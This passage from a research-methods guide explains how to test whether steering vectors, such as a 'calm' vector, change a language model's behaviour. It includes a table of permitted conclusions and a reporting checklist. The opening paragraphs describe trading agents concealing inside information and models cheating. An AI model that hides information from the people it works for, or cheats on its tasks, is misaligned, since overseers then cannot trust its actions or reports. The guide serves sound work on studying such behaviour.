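Shkolnikov applies this rule explicitly. He told some of his trading agents to maximise returns and varied whether hiding the inside information would keep or forfeit the profits. The instruction increased concealment even when concealment forfeited the profits. Because the checks of whether the models understood the payoffs fell below his standard, he reports the comparison as exploratory and does not treat it as evidence about the payoffs or as a sign that the models were not pursuing profit.

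For the "calm" vector, the researcher could likewise report that it reduced cheating, but not that calm was the reason. She should keep every item and model in the analysis, whether or not it passed the checks. Dropping the failures after seeing them would select the cases that already favoured the expected answer.

### Results and the conclusions they permit

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
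| The test passes every check | In this set-up, the vector makes both the lettered answers and the writing calmer |
| The lettered checks pass, but the writing does not clearly change | The vector moves lettered answers about calm |
| The writing changes, but the lettered answers do not | The vector changes the writing, and the lettered test is a poor check for it |
| The positive control fails | A null result is uninformative, and a shift may be only a word or letter preference |
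| The positive control passes, and the 90% interval for the vector's effect lies within ±0.5 nats | Any effect on this test is smaller than 0.5 nats |
| The positive control passes, but the interval includes zero and extends beyond 0.5 nats | The result is inconclusive |
| Random vectors produce a similar shift | The test gives no evidence of an effect specific to this vector |
| Control questions show a similar shift | The vector favours a word or answer, and the test gives no evidence of calm |
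| The letter shift exceeds the concept shift | The vector mainly moves the label, and any concept effect needs separate evidence |
| The manipulation check fails, but the later outcome changes | The vector affects the outcome, for reasons not yet known |

A paper that relies on such a test should report:

- the claim, the pass marks, when the researcher fixed them, and any later changes
- the model version, client, system prompt and reasoning setting, and the vector's layer, strength and token positions
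- the exact prompts, answer tokens and scoring rule, with the candidate mass and refusals in each condition
- the log-odds for every order and condition, as well as the concept and letter shifts
- the size of the positive control and the smallest shift the test could detect
- the results for random vectors and control questions, separately
- the number of independent items, the exclusions and the method for calculating intervals
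- the written answers and how the raters judged them
- every failed check, including those that led to a new version of the test
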